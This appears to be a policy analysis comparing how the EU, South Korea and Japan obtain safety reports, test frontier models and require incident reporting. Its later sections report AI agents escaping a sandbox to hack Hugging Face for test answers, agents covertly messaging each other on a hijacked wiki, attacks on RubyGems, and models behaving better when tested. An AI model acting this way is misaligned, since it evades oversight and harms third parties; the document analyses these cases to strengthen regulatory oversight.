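Anyone can read the reports on the OECD's website. The OECD analyses them and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next study. In its first study (2025), it found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing. This finding relies on what the organisations wrote about themselves.

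The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They may ask for further information that stays private, but they do not verify the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A developer could describe thorough tests for biological weapons that it never ran, and the OECD would publish the report. Employees or journalists might expose the lie, but a regulator with access to the test results would be a much more reliable check.

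In a study published by the Brookings Institution, Bogen and colleagues found that the 2025 format made reports hard to compare and that the reports' intended audience was unclear. They recommended stronger verification. The 2026 version has made comparison easier, but the OECD still does not check whether the answers are true.

The reports also suggest that binding law shapes what companies do voluntarily. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the 2025 reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. Japan, which relies on voluntary measures, may therefore benefit from safety work that developers do partly because of EU law.

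### What refusing the Code has meant since August 2026

The Commission had warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

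Expecting a non-signatory to match every chapter of a voluntary text is demanding. If the AI Office does so, refusing to sign changes how the company proves its compliance much more than what it has to do.

It is less clear whether non-signatories have received more requests. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers of the most advanced models received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Such contact is probably easier for signatories, which meet the AI Office in the taskforce, but Virkkunen did not cite signing as the reason. Meta did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted it.

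The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It lists only 22 signatories, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies it asked were not on the list. But Article 53 requires the summary whether or not a company is a signatory, so a signatory that failed to publish one could also have been asked.

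Signing the Code has not protected companies from scrutiny after safety incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Both companies accepted the whole Code, and so far they are under the most visible pressure. This reflects the incidents more than the Code, but a developer deciding whether to sign might notice that Meta has not publicly faced anything comparable under these rules.

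The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. If they are right, outsiders can tell from a signature what a company has promised, but not how well it keeps the promise.

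### Representatives and safety results in South Korea

South Korea has no code for developers to sign, so a developer would accept commitments there by carrying out two duties: appointing a domestic representative, where the act requires one, and submitting safety results under Article 32.

The International Trade Administration says a foreign company may also need a representative if MSIT has fined it for disobeying an order to suspend a service or correct a breach. The requirement could therefore apply to a smaller company that falls below the revenue and user thresholds.

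Under Article 36 of the act, the operator appoints the representative in writing and notifies the ministry. The representative submits the operator's safety results and helps the operator meet its duties for high-impact AI. If the representative breaks the act while doing this, the law treats the breach as the operator's own. The ministry therefore has someone it can reach in Seoul, though the people who understand the model's dangers will usually be in California or Hangzhou.

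Some of the largest developers may not need a representative. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in 2025, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have had South Korean subsidiaries for years. But the company that develops a model is often legally separate from the local subsidiary, which may only sell advertising or cloud services. The ministry would have to decide whether such a subsidiary counts as the developer's own business office.

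The ministry can fine a foreign company up to 30 million won for failing to appoint a required representative. During the grace period, though, a developer with no other reason to appoint one could wait at little cost.

Safety results are even harder to trace. In January, the ministry reportedly took the view that no existing model met the test for high-performance AI systems. If it still takes that view, no developer has had to submit anything. Even if some have, Article 32 does not require anyone to publish the results, so a developer could comply fully without the public knowing.

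## Government testing and inspection

To judge whether a model is dangerous, officials need the developer's test results or, better still, the model itself, not just a signature or a published report. The EU's AI Office can demand both the results and the model, though probably not before the model's release. South Korea's science ministry, MSIT, can demand documents and inspect offices when it suspects a breach of the law. Japan's government can request test results or access to a model but cannot compel developers to provide them.

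### Documents and access under the EU's Act

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation that Chapter V obliges it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, so it can use these requests for routine supervision as well as investigations.

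Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the answers to an Article 91 request are not enough to tell. The Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its dangers, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats such an alert as a condition for this second kind of evaluation, but "in particular" implies that the Office can also act without one. The Office must consult the European AI Board before either kind of evaluation, but the board cannot block it.

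The Office can ask for access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including the source code. Testers who use the API see the model with all its safeguards. To test the model's full knowledge, they would need either permission to fine-tune it or a version that does not refuse requests. The reference to other technical means seems broad enough to cover this. Detailed rules on how providers must grant access and how the Commission appoints independent experts to run the tests entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

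Neither article lets officials enter a developer's premises. The Commission does have a power to enter premises under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. An evaluation might show that a model can write malware, but not that an engineer had warned managers about it. The Office would have to request a record of the warning, so it would need some reason to think one existed.

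### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

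In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, 2025). But it did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026), so there was nobody to send alerts for the first ten months of that period.

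Most of the scientific panel's 60 members are academics who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. They are well placed to notice if a model on sale is better at hacking than its developer claims. They are much less likely to know about a model that only its developer has used, unless an employee tells them or the Commission passes on information.

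### Whether the powers apply before release

When a developer finishes training a model that crosses the compute threshold, the AI Office should know that the model exists before it is released, because the developer must notify the Commission when it learns that the training run will cross the threshold. If the developer sells other models in the EU, the Office can also demand documents about those, including the safety framework that signatories of the Code apply to all their systemic-risk models.

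The Office's power to demand access to the new model is less clear, because an evaluation at this stage would examine the testing and development that Article 2(8) excludes. The dispute over when the safety duties begin therefore also affects when the Office can inspect. The Commission would have a stronger case, for both the duties and inspection, if the model were an updated version of one already on the market.

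Before a release, the Office mostly sees what a developer chooses to show it. Even a signatory of the Code does not have to send its model report until the day of release.

### The first requests for information

During the first year, the AI Office relied on informal dialogue, an approach Mätzler describes as very cooperative. Its formal requests of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but may not answer it falsely. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests and requires the provider to supply the information, so a company that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

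*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests in that first round. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The letters went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office, so they did not necessarily reach those with the most dangerous models.

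The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin on 14 October that the safety questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security question partly concerned whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

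By then the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their escaped agents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Formal requests carry the threat of a fine, and they can also be a legal precondition for evaluating a model. If the Office wants to evaluate a model because it lacks the information to judge compliance, it must first have tried to get that information under Article 91. Documents that a company volunteered would not satisfy this condition.

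The Commission wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Scientific Panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. This matters because the Commission has no inspectors inside the companies and depends on the developers' monitoring to learn what their models have done.

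The Commission has moved slowly given how fast the danger changes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Commission was still assessing written answers in early December. In their November open letter to EU leaders, civil-society groups urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, which suggests that it had not begun any. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. However, the Commission's powers were only two months old at the time, and a hurried decision might not have survived in court.

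### The EU cybersecurity agency's access to two models

One part of the EU, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, has been able to test frontier models directly. On 10 September 2026 the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had earlier received access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Mythos 5's hacking abilities had raised concerns, and since June Anthropic had offered the model only to a limited number of approved partners.

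ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and it obtained both models by consent. Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and the agreement left out its newer model, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Virkkunen had earlier told members of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Yet more than a month after the powers to require access began, the Commission still credited access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

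The Commission may have preferred to finish a nearly complete negotiation rather than start a formal procedure that a developer could challenge. If Anthropic had not yet supplied Mythos 5 to anyone in the EU, the Commission might also have doubted that it could compel access. In either case, Anthropic decided when the agency could start and which model it could test. Testing the second-newest model is only a partial substitute for a government worried about the most dangerous one.

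### The size of the AI Office's safety staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

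Britain's AI Security Institute has about 200 staff and the equivalent American body about 60, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. Neither has the AI Office's legal power to demand a model, but the British institute has tested some of the strongest models before release because developers agreed to it. The EU has far fewer people than Britain to do this work. Independent experts can help with evaluations, but Christoph points out that few people outside the developers are qualified to assess a frontier model.

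### South Korea's testing institute

By August 2026 the Korean AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models from South Korea and abroad, but none before its release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. The government had no legal or institutional channel for receiving and inspecting models in advance. The ministry replied that governments very rarely evaluate commercial models and publish the results, as the institute had done for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. This does not answer the criticism, because results published after a launch can help customers choose between models but cannot prevent the launch. The ministry did not say whether it would introduce testing before release.

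The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, gave a slightly different account in his November interview with 김. He said its achievements included an evaluation of the government-backed sovereign models, and assessments it helped make before Kakao and the National Assembly began using AI. These assessments may have covered services built on models that were already available, or taken place after August.

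Its testers examine models for cyberattack skills, threats to national security and autonomous behaviour by agents, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. Kim said a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean, so foreign test scores are not enough. He also said testers can no longer rely on a fixed list of questions, and must watch an agent use several tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a task. These tests use more computing power and cost more because they are longer and testers have to repeat them.

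Kim said that access to models remains a main problem. Companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to run a test, he said, and it must secure access through both diplomacy and rule changes. He has also asked the government to build a testing facility cut off from outside networks, where an agent that misbehaves cannot damage other systems.

The institute is also short of money. MSIT plans to budget 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust in 2027, or 0.3% of its total budget, according to 박. That would be 36% more than in 2026, but the money also covers work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so the institute can receive only part of it.

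### The ministry's power to investigate

The institute cannot compel a developer to do anything, but MSIT has some power to investigate. Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the ministry demand materials from an operator if it finds, suspects or receives a report of a breach of certain duties, including the safety duties in Article 32. It can also send officials to the operator's offices to examine its books and documents. In this respect the ministry's power is stronger than the AI Office's, because officials can look for records that a company might leave out of a written answer.

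South Korea's inspection power is weaker than the EU's in other respects. The ministry needs a suspicion or a complaint to investigate, whereas the AI Office can send a routine request to any provider. Article 40 also does not expressly mention testing a model, so officials might find a report on a model's hacking skills but be unable to check its accuracy. If the developer is American, its Seoul office may hold only sales records, while the test results and the model itself are in the United States.

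In January, the ministry reportedly believed that no existing model was a high-performance AI system. If it still believes this, it has no reason to suspect that any frontier model breaches Article 32. It would first have to reconsider which systems are covered, which is hard without the compute figures that only developers have. It might request these figures on the ground that it suspects a system it had treated as uncovered is in fact covered, but the developer could reply that this is a guess.

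### Japan's institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which develops evaluation methods and standards for the government, had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. In its report on 2025, the institute describes difficulty recruiting, partly because of limits on civil servants' pay. It works with 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies, whose different rules on handling information make it hard to act quickly. The government's Basic Plan of December 2025 promised to roughly double the institute's staff.

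Much of its work so far has gone into tools for companies to test their own AI systems. Besides its evaluation guide, it publishes a guide to red-teaming. In September 2025 it released free software and test questions that put both guides into practice, and about ten companies later joined a task force to suggest improvements. These tools probably help a Japanese company that wants to check its customer-service chatbot. They are less useful for finding out whether a foreign frontier model would evade a shutdown, because the developer decides whether to run the tests and whether to share the results.

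The institute also takes part in joint tests with similar bodies in other countries, including South Korea's. One examined how to evaluate models consistently in different languages, and a later one dealt with agents. These tests improve all the institutes' methods, but they don't give any institute a right to access a developer's unreleased model. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. Its report describes this as cooperation on a trusted AI ecosystem and does not mention access to models.

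The institute plans to create an environment in which outsiders can evaluate AI, and eventually to assess how people might abuse frontier models. It also plans to give technical support to the government's investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, for example into deepfakes and copyright infringement. Investigators can study these from published images and videos, but neither the institute nor the government could examine a developer's unreleased model without the developer's consent.

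### What a refusal would cost

| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make a legal demand | AI Office | MSIT | Nobody |
| Documents | Any provider, without suspicion | On suspicion or complaint | With consent |
| Entry to offices | Not under Articles 91 and 92 | On suspicion or complaint | With consent |
| Access to test the model | Yes, if the conditions in Article 92 are met | Not expressly | With consent |
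| Before release | Disputed | No established procedure | With consent |
| Maximum fine for refusing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, perhaps nothing | None |

The EU's maximum fine is the same whether a provider breaches a safety duty, ignores a request for information or denies access to its model. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or 3%. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for ignoring requests and denying access, but Article 101 does not make that distinction. The 1% figure appears elsewhere in the Act, for companies that mislead national authorities. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to show that the refusal was intentional or negligent and hear the company. The company could then go to court, so payment might be years away.

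In South Korea, the same developer would risk a fine of less than €20,000, and it is unclear whether even that fine applies to refusing an inspection. The law firm Cooley states that MSIT can fine a company for this, but the list of fines in Article 43 of the act appears to cover only three breaches: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying an order. MSIT's general grace period for investigations and fines makes an early penalty even less likely. In Japan, the developer would not be fined under the AI Promotion Act for refusing, although the government could criticise it publicly.

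The size of the fine matters most when a developer has something to hide. A company whose model did well on its safety tests may be glad to let officials confirm the results. But if the tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, paying €20,000 to keep the results private would be very cheap. Hiding the results from the EU could cost the company more than it expects to earn there from the model.

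### The case for testing before release

Government testers, unlike the developer, don't profit from a model's launch. They may also know things the developer doesn't, such as which laboratory techniques a terrorist group has struggled with or how hospitals defend their networks. If they test a model only after its release, thousands of people may already have had the chance to exploit any danger they find.

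Some evidence suggests that such tests produce useful information. Money Today reports that the British institute received an OpenAI model before its release and tested whether it could complete an attack on a simulated company network that would take experts about 20 hours. The model succeeded in two of ten attempts. A developer or government could use that result to decide who should get the model first and which defences need repair.

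The British tests and those of the American institute are voluntary. In August 2026 the White House discussed a plan under which developers would give government teams access for up to 30 days before releasing their most advanced closed models. Participants also discussed exempting open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model if a later test finds problems.

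Developers have good reason to worry about secrecy, because the weights of a frontier model are extremely valuable and a copy on a government server gives spies another place to steal them from. Testers can avoid this risk by using the model on the developer's own computers, but the developer might then see their questions and train the model to answer those questions safely. To prevent that, officials would need either a secure facility of their own, like the one Kim has requested, or a way to hide their questions from the developer.

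Limited capacity is a weaker objection to government testing than it seems, at least for a law that covers few models. If 40 frontier models a year each needed five people for 20 business days, the period that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most risks, testing would take 4,000 person-days, or about 18 people working for a year. The AI Office could just about do this with half its safety staff, although they would have to abandon other work. Simulated attacks by agents might also take much longer. The Japanese institute could not do it with its present staff, most of whom have other jobs to do. Governments could share the work, but a developer that agreed to show its model to one government might object to sharing the results with others.

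Delay also has drawbacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute observes that companies replace AI products every month or quarter, so a 30-day wait could use up a third of a model's time as the latest version. The wait could also keep a model that finds security flaws from the people who need to fix them. Officials could reduce both problems by testing the model while the developer finishes its own checks. There is often time for this in the EU, because developers must notify the Commission during training.

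A government test can also give false reassurance. Testers may miss rare behaviour, and a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If officials had to approve every release, the public might treat their approval as proof of safety, and the officials might be slow to admit a mistake. A right to test models before release, without a duty to approve them, avoids some of these problems because the developer remains responsible for deciding whether its model is safe. The EU could create such a right by changing Article 92 to cover any model that a provider has notified to the Commission. South Korea would need to add one to its act and raise its fines considerably to give frontier developers much reason to comply.

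## Reporting serious incidents

Some dangers will only show up when something goes wrong, even after careful testing by developers and governments. Officials then need to learn of the incident quickly, usually from the developer, because it has the logs. The EU already requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. South Korea has drafted a rule with a 24-hour deadline, and Japan has no reporting duty specific to AI.

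### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities, as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

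Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

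A serious incident can occur without a malfunction, because the definition includes indirect causes. If someone poisons a neighbour by following a chatbot's accurate instructions, the death should count even though the chatbot worked as designed.

The definition is narrow in other ways. If an agent cut off a city's electricity for a day, the disruption might not count as irreversible once the power came back, although harm to people's health could still make the blackout reportable. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) covers the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems in Article 73 and expressly excludes the one for general-purpose models.

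The definition mentions neither cyberattacks nor loss of control. As worded, it covers a break-in only if it leads to one of the listed harms. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would probably not have caused any of those harms.

### The Code's deadlines and the Commission's template

The Act does not define "undue delay", but Commitment 9 in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for signatories (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

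| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

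The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm. Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can still be spreading, while it may take time to connect a death to a conversation with a chatbot.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can analyse the causes later, including which inputs produced the harmful output and which safeguards failed. After the first report, it sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

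Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. The first report is due by 6 March. If the company files it that day, an update is due by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. The Code treats an incident as resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. It sets no deadline for these measures, so a company that takes longer to resolve an incident also has longer to file its final report.

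Signatories must also look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell customers and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents, and keep their records for at least five years.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file. Act legal suggests the template should have included a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

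A provider that has not signed the Code can also use the template, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it. If such a provider took three weeks to report a cyberattack, the AI Office would have to argue that the delay was "undue". The Code's five-day deadline would be a natural comparison, though the provider could reply that it never accepted that deadline.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and had put the agents in a sandbox without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems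 to steal the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to do this.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its agents were responsible, and it also reported the incident to the AI Office. Separately, Anthropic's Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. At the end of the month, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026).

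It is hard to tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role from Hugging Face's announcement, it had until 21 July, but the deadline was earlier if its own monitoring had already alerted it. An informal briefing might also not contain everything the Code requires in a first report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

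### The German wiki and RubyGems

The second case began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. For two months they used it to message one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which no monitoring by OpenAI or the AI Office had caught, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything.

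Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case, which leaves some doubt about whether a report existed. Euractiv linked this to its earlier article about Regnier's warning that incident reports are not a tick-box exercise. Reuters quoted the same warning, so the two outlets may have understood him differently. Reuters' version seems more reliable because it says the Commission explicitly confirmed receiving the report, which PYMNTS also notes.

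The third case became public on 11 September, when independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had in May targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages. The researchers said that the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

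A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal incident report. Euractiv says EU rules required a report. The spokesperson, as reported, did not clearly say so, and Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

Neither case fits the definition easily. On the wiki, the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The 18,000 unwanted posts did some damage to the website's owner, but this is hard to call serious harm to property because the site was dormant. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the case doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories.

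Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident depends on disputed facts. If the agents only retrieved public information, OpenAI had nothing to report. If they broke in, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches probably applied. If they tried to break in and failed, there was an attack but no breach. The Code's rule about reasonable suspicion does little to resolve this, because it concerns whether a model caused a breach rather than whether a breach happened.

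Both incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, began. But if OpenAI was required to report the RubyGems incident and never did, the Commission could argue that the infringement continued after that date. Euractiv thinks OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face incident, the most serious of its known incidents, but not the RubyGems one. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

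### Whether the next escape would be reportable

Bastians and Herbosch think that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that the break-in was reportable. Citing the same article, they write that the Act's definition arguably would not cover it, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property.

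The Commission can reply that its guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. The Code has its own category for such breaches. Under its glossary, however, the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident". A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline only determines when to report a breach that already meets the definition in Article 3(49).

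On that narrow reading, whether an escape is reportable depends largely on chance. Suppose an agent gets out of its sandbox and breaks into a company's server. If it deletes years of research, the company has probably suffered serious harm to property. If it exposes patients' records, it may have caused an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But if it only copies some test answers, it may have caused none of the listed harms. The developer's security failed in the same way in each case, and the AI Office most needs to know about that failure. Most of the reported attacks by rogue agents did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

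It may also matter which model was involved. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released, The Next Web reports. The Commission has a firmer basis to act if the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the developer can argue that the Act does not apply to laboratory tests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, contends that models a company never releases may still be covered. Recital 115 also supports the Commission, because under it providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

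A provider that is unsure whether to report an incident has good reasons to do so. The burden of reporting is small compared with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. But it can bring scrutiny that the provider would avoid if nobody discovered the incident. OpenAI received further demands for information after it reported the Hugging Face incident. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that voluntary disclosure exposes more cooperative companies to greater scrutiny.

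The Commission could remove some of the doubt by publishing guidance on serious incidents for general-purpose models, like the guidance it has drafted for high-risk systems. But only the Court of Justice could settle what the current definition means, and adding loss of control or cyberattacks to it would require the legislature to amend the law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that reporting rules expressly cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.

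GovAI also criticises the EU for not requiring independent investigations of reported incidents or making developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. OpenAI allowed the research organisation METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but this was voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered.

### South Korea's draft rule on accidents

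Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators to monitor and respond to safety accidents, but it sets no deadline for reporting an individual accident to the science ministry, MSIT. Whether it requires such a report at all is doubtful, and an operator could plausibly describe the accident in its next regular submission. BSA, the software trade association, describes the reporting duty in the August 2026 draft safety notice as new, which supports this reading.

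Article 8(3) of the draft would require the operator to send MSIT three reports on an accident. The first would be due within 24 hours of the operator becoming aware of the accident. The second, due within seven days of the first, would describe the operator's initial response. The third, due within 15 days of the first, would explain the outcome and cover the cause, the extent of the damage, what the operator had done to remove any remaining danger, and how it would prevent a repetition.

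These deadlines are much shorter than the EU's. An operator that learned of a cyberattack on 1 March and reported it on 2 March would have to submit its final report by 17 March, before a signatory of the EU's Code would have to send its first update.

BSA objects to both the first and last deadlines. It contrasts the first, 24-hour deadline with the EU's deadlines for high-risk systems, which range from two to 15 days, and with California's law, which normally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The objection to the 24-hour deadline is fairly weak, because the first report only has to notify the ministry that an accident has occurred. South Korean companies are also used to such deadlines, since the country's network law has required online services to report hacks within 24 hours since 2024.

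The objection to the final deadline is much stronger. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack. An operator that had to explain a comparable accident within about two weeks might send the ministry a guess. BSA wants operators to submit the final report as soon as practicable instead. Requiring regular updates, as the EU does, would probably be better, because it gives investigators time while making the company keep reporting.

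BSA also complains that the draft is unclear about when an operator becomes "aware". It could be when the company first suspects an accident, has reason to believe one has happened, or has confirmed it. BSA prefers confirmation, which would reduce false alarms but also let a company investigate for weeks before the 24 hours began. The EU's standard of reasonably likely suspicion avoids this problem, and the Korean ministry could adopt it.

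Another gap concerns who has to report. If a bank builds a service on a developer's model and the service causes an accident, the developer may not find out unless the bank tells it. BSA reasonably asks that nobody be liable for failing to report an accident they could not have known about. The ministry could grant this exception and also require the bank to inform the developer, so that the accident still gets reported.

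The draft's definition might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face more easily than the EU's does. It includes cases in which a risk to fundamental rights, such as property or privacy, materialises, and it does not expressly require the harm in these cases to be serious. BSA fears that operators might therefore have to report even inaccurate answers. But the duty would apply only to high-performance AI systems, so an operator whose smaller system caused a major accident would not have to report it under this rule.

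### Japan's power to study cases

Japan's government can study harmful cases and advise companies under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, but the act does not require developers to report such cases to the government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Japan had passed its act two months earlier. The guidelines that followed in December are voluntary, so they do not create a duty to report.

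General laws cover part of the gap. If an escaped agent stole patient records from a Japanese hospital, the hospital would normally have to report the leak to the privacy regulator, starting with a preliminary report within about three to five days. The hospital could say which records were stolen, but it probably would not know which model had attacked it, what the developer had been testing or whether the agent was still active. The developer would know more about the attack, but would have no duty under the AI Promotion Act to volunteer that information.

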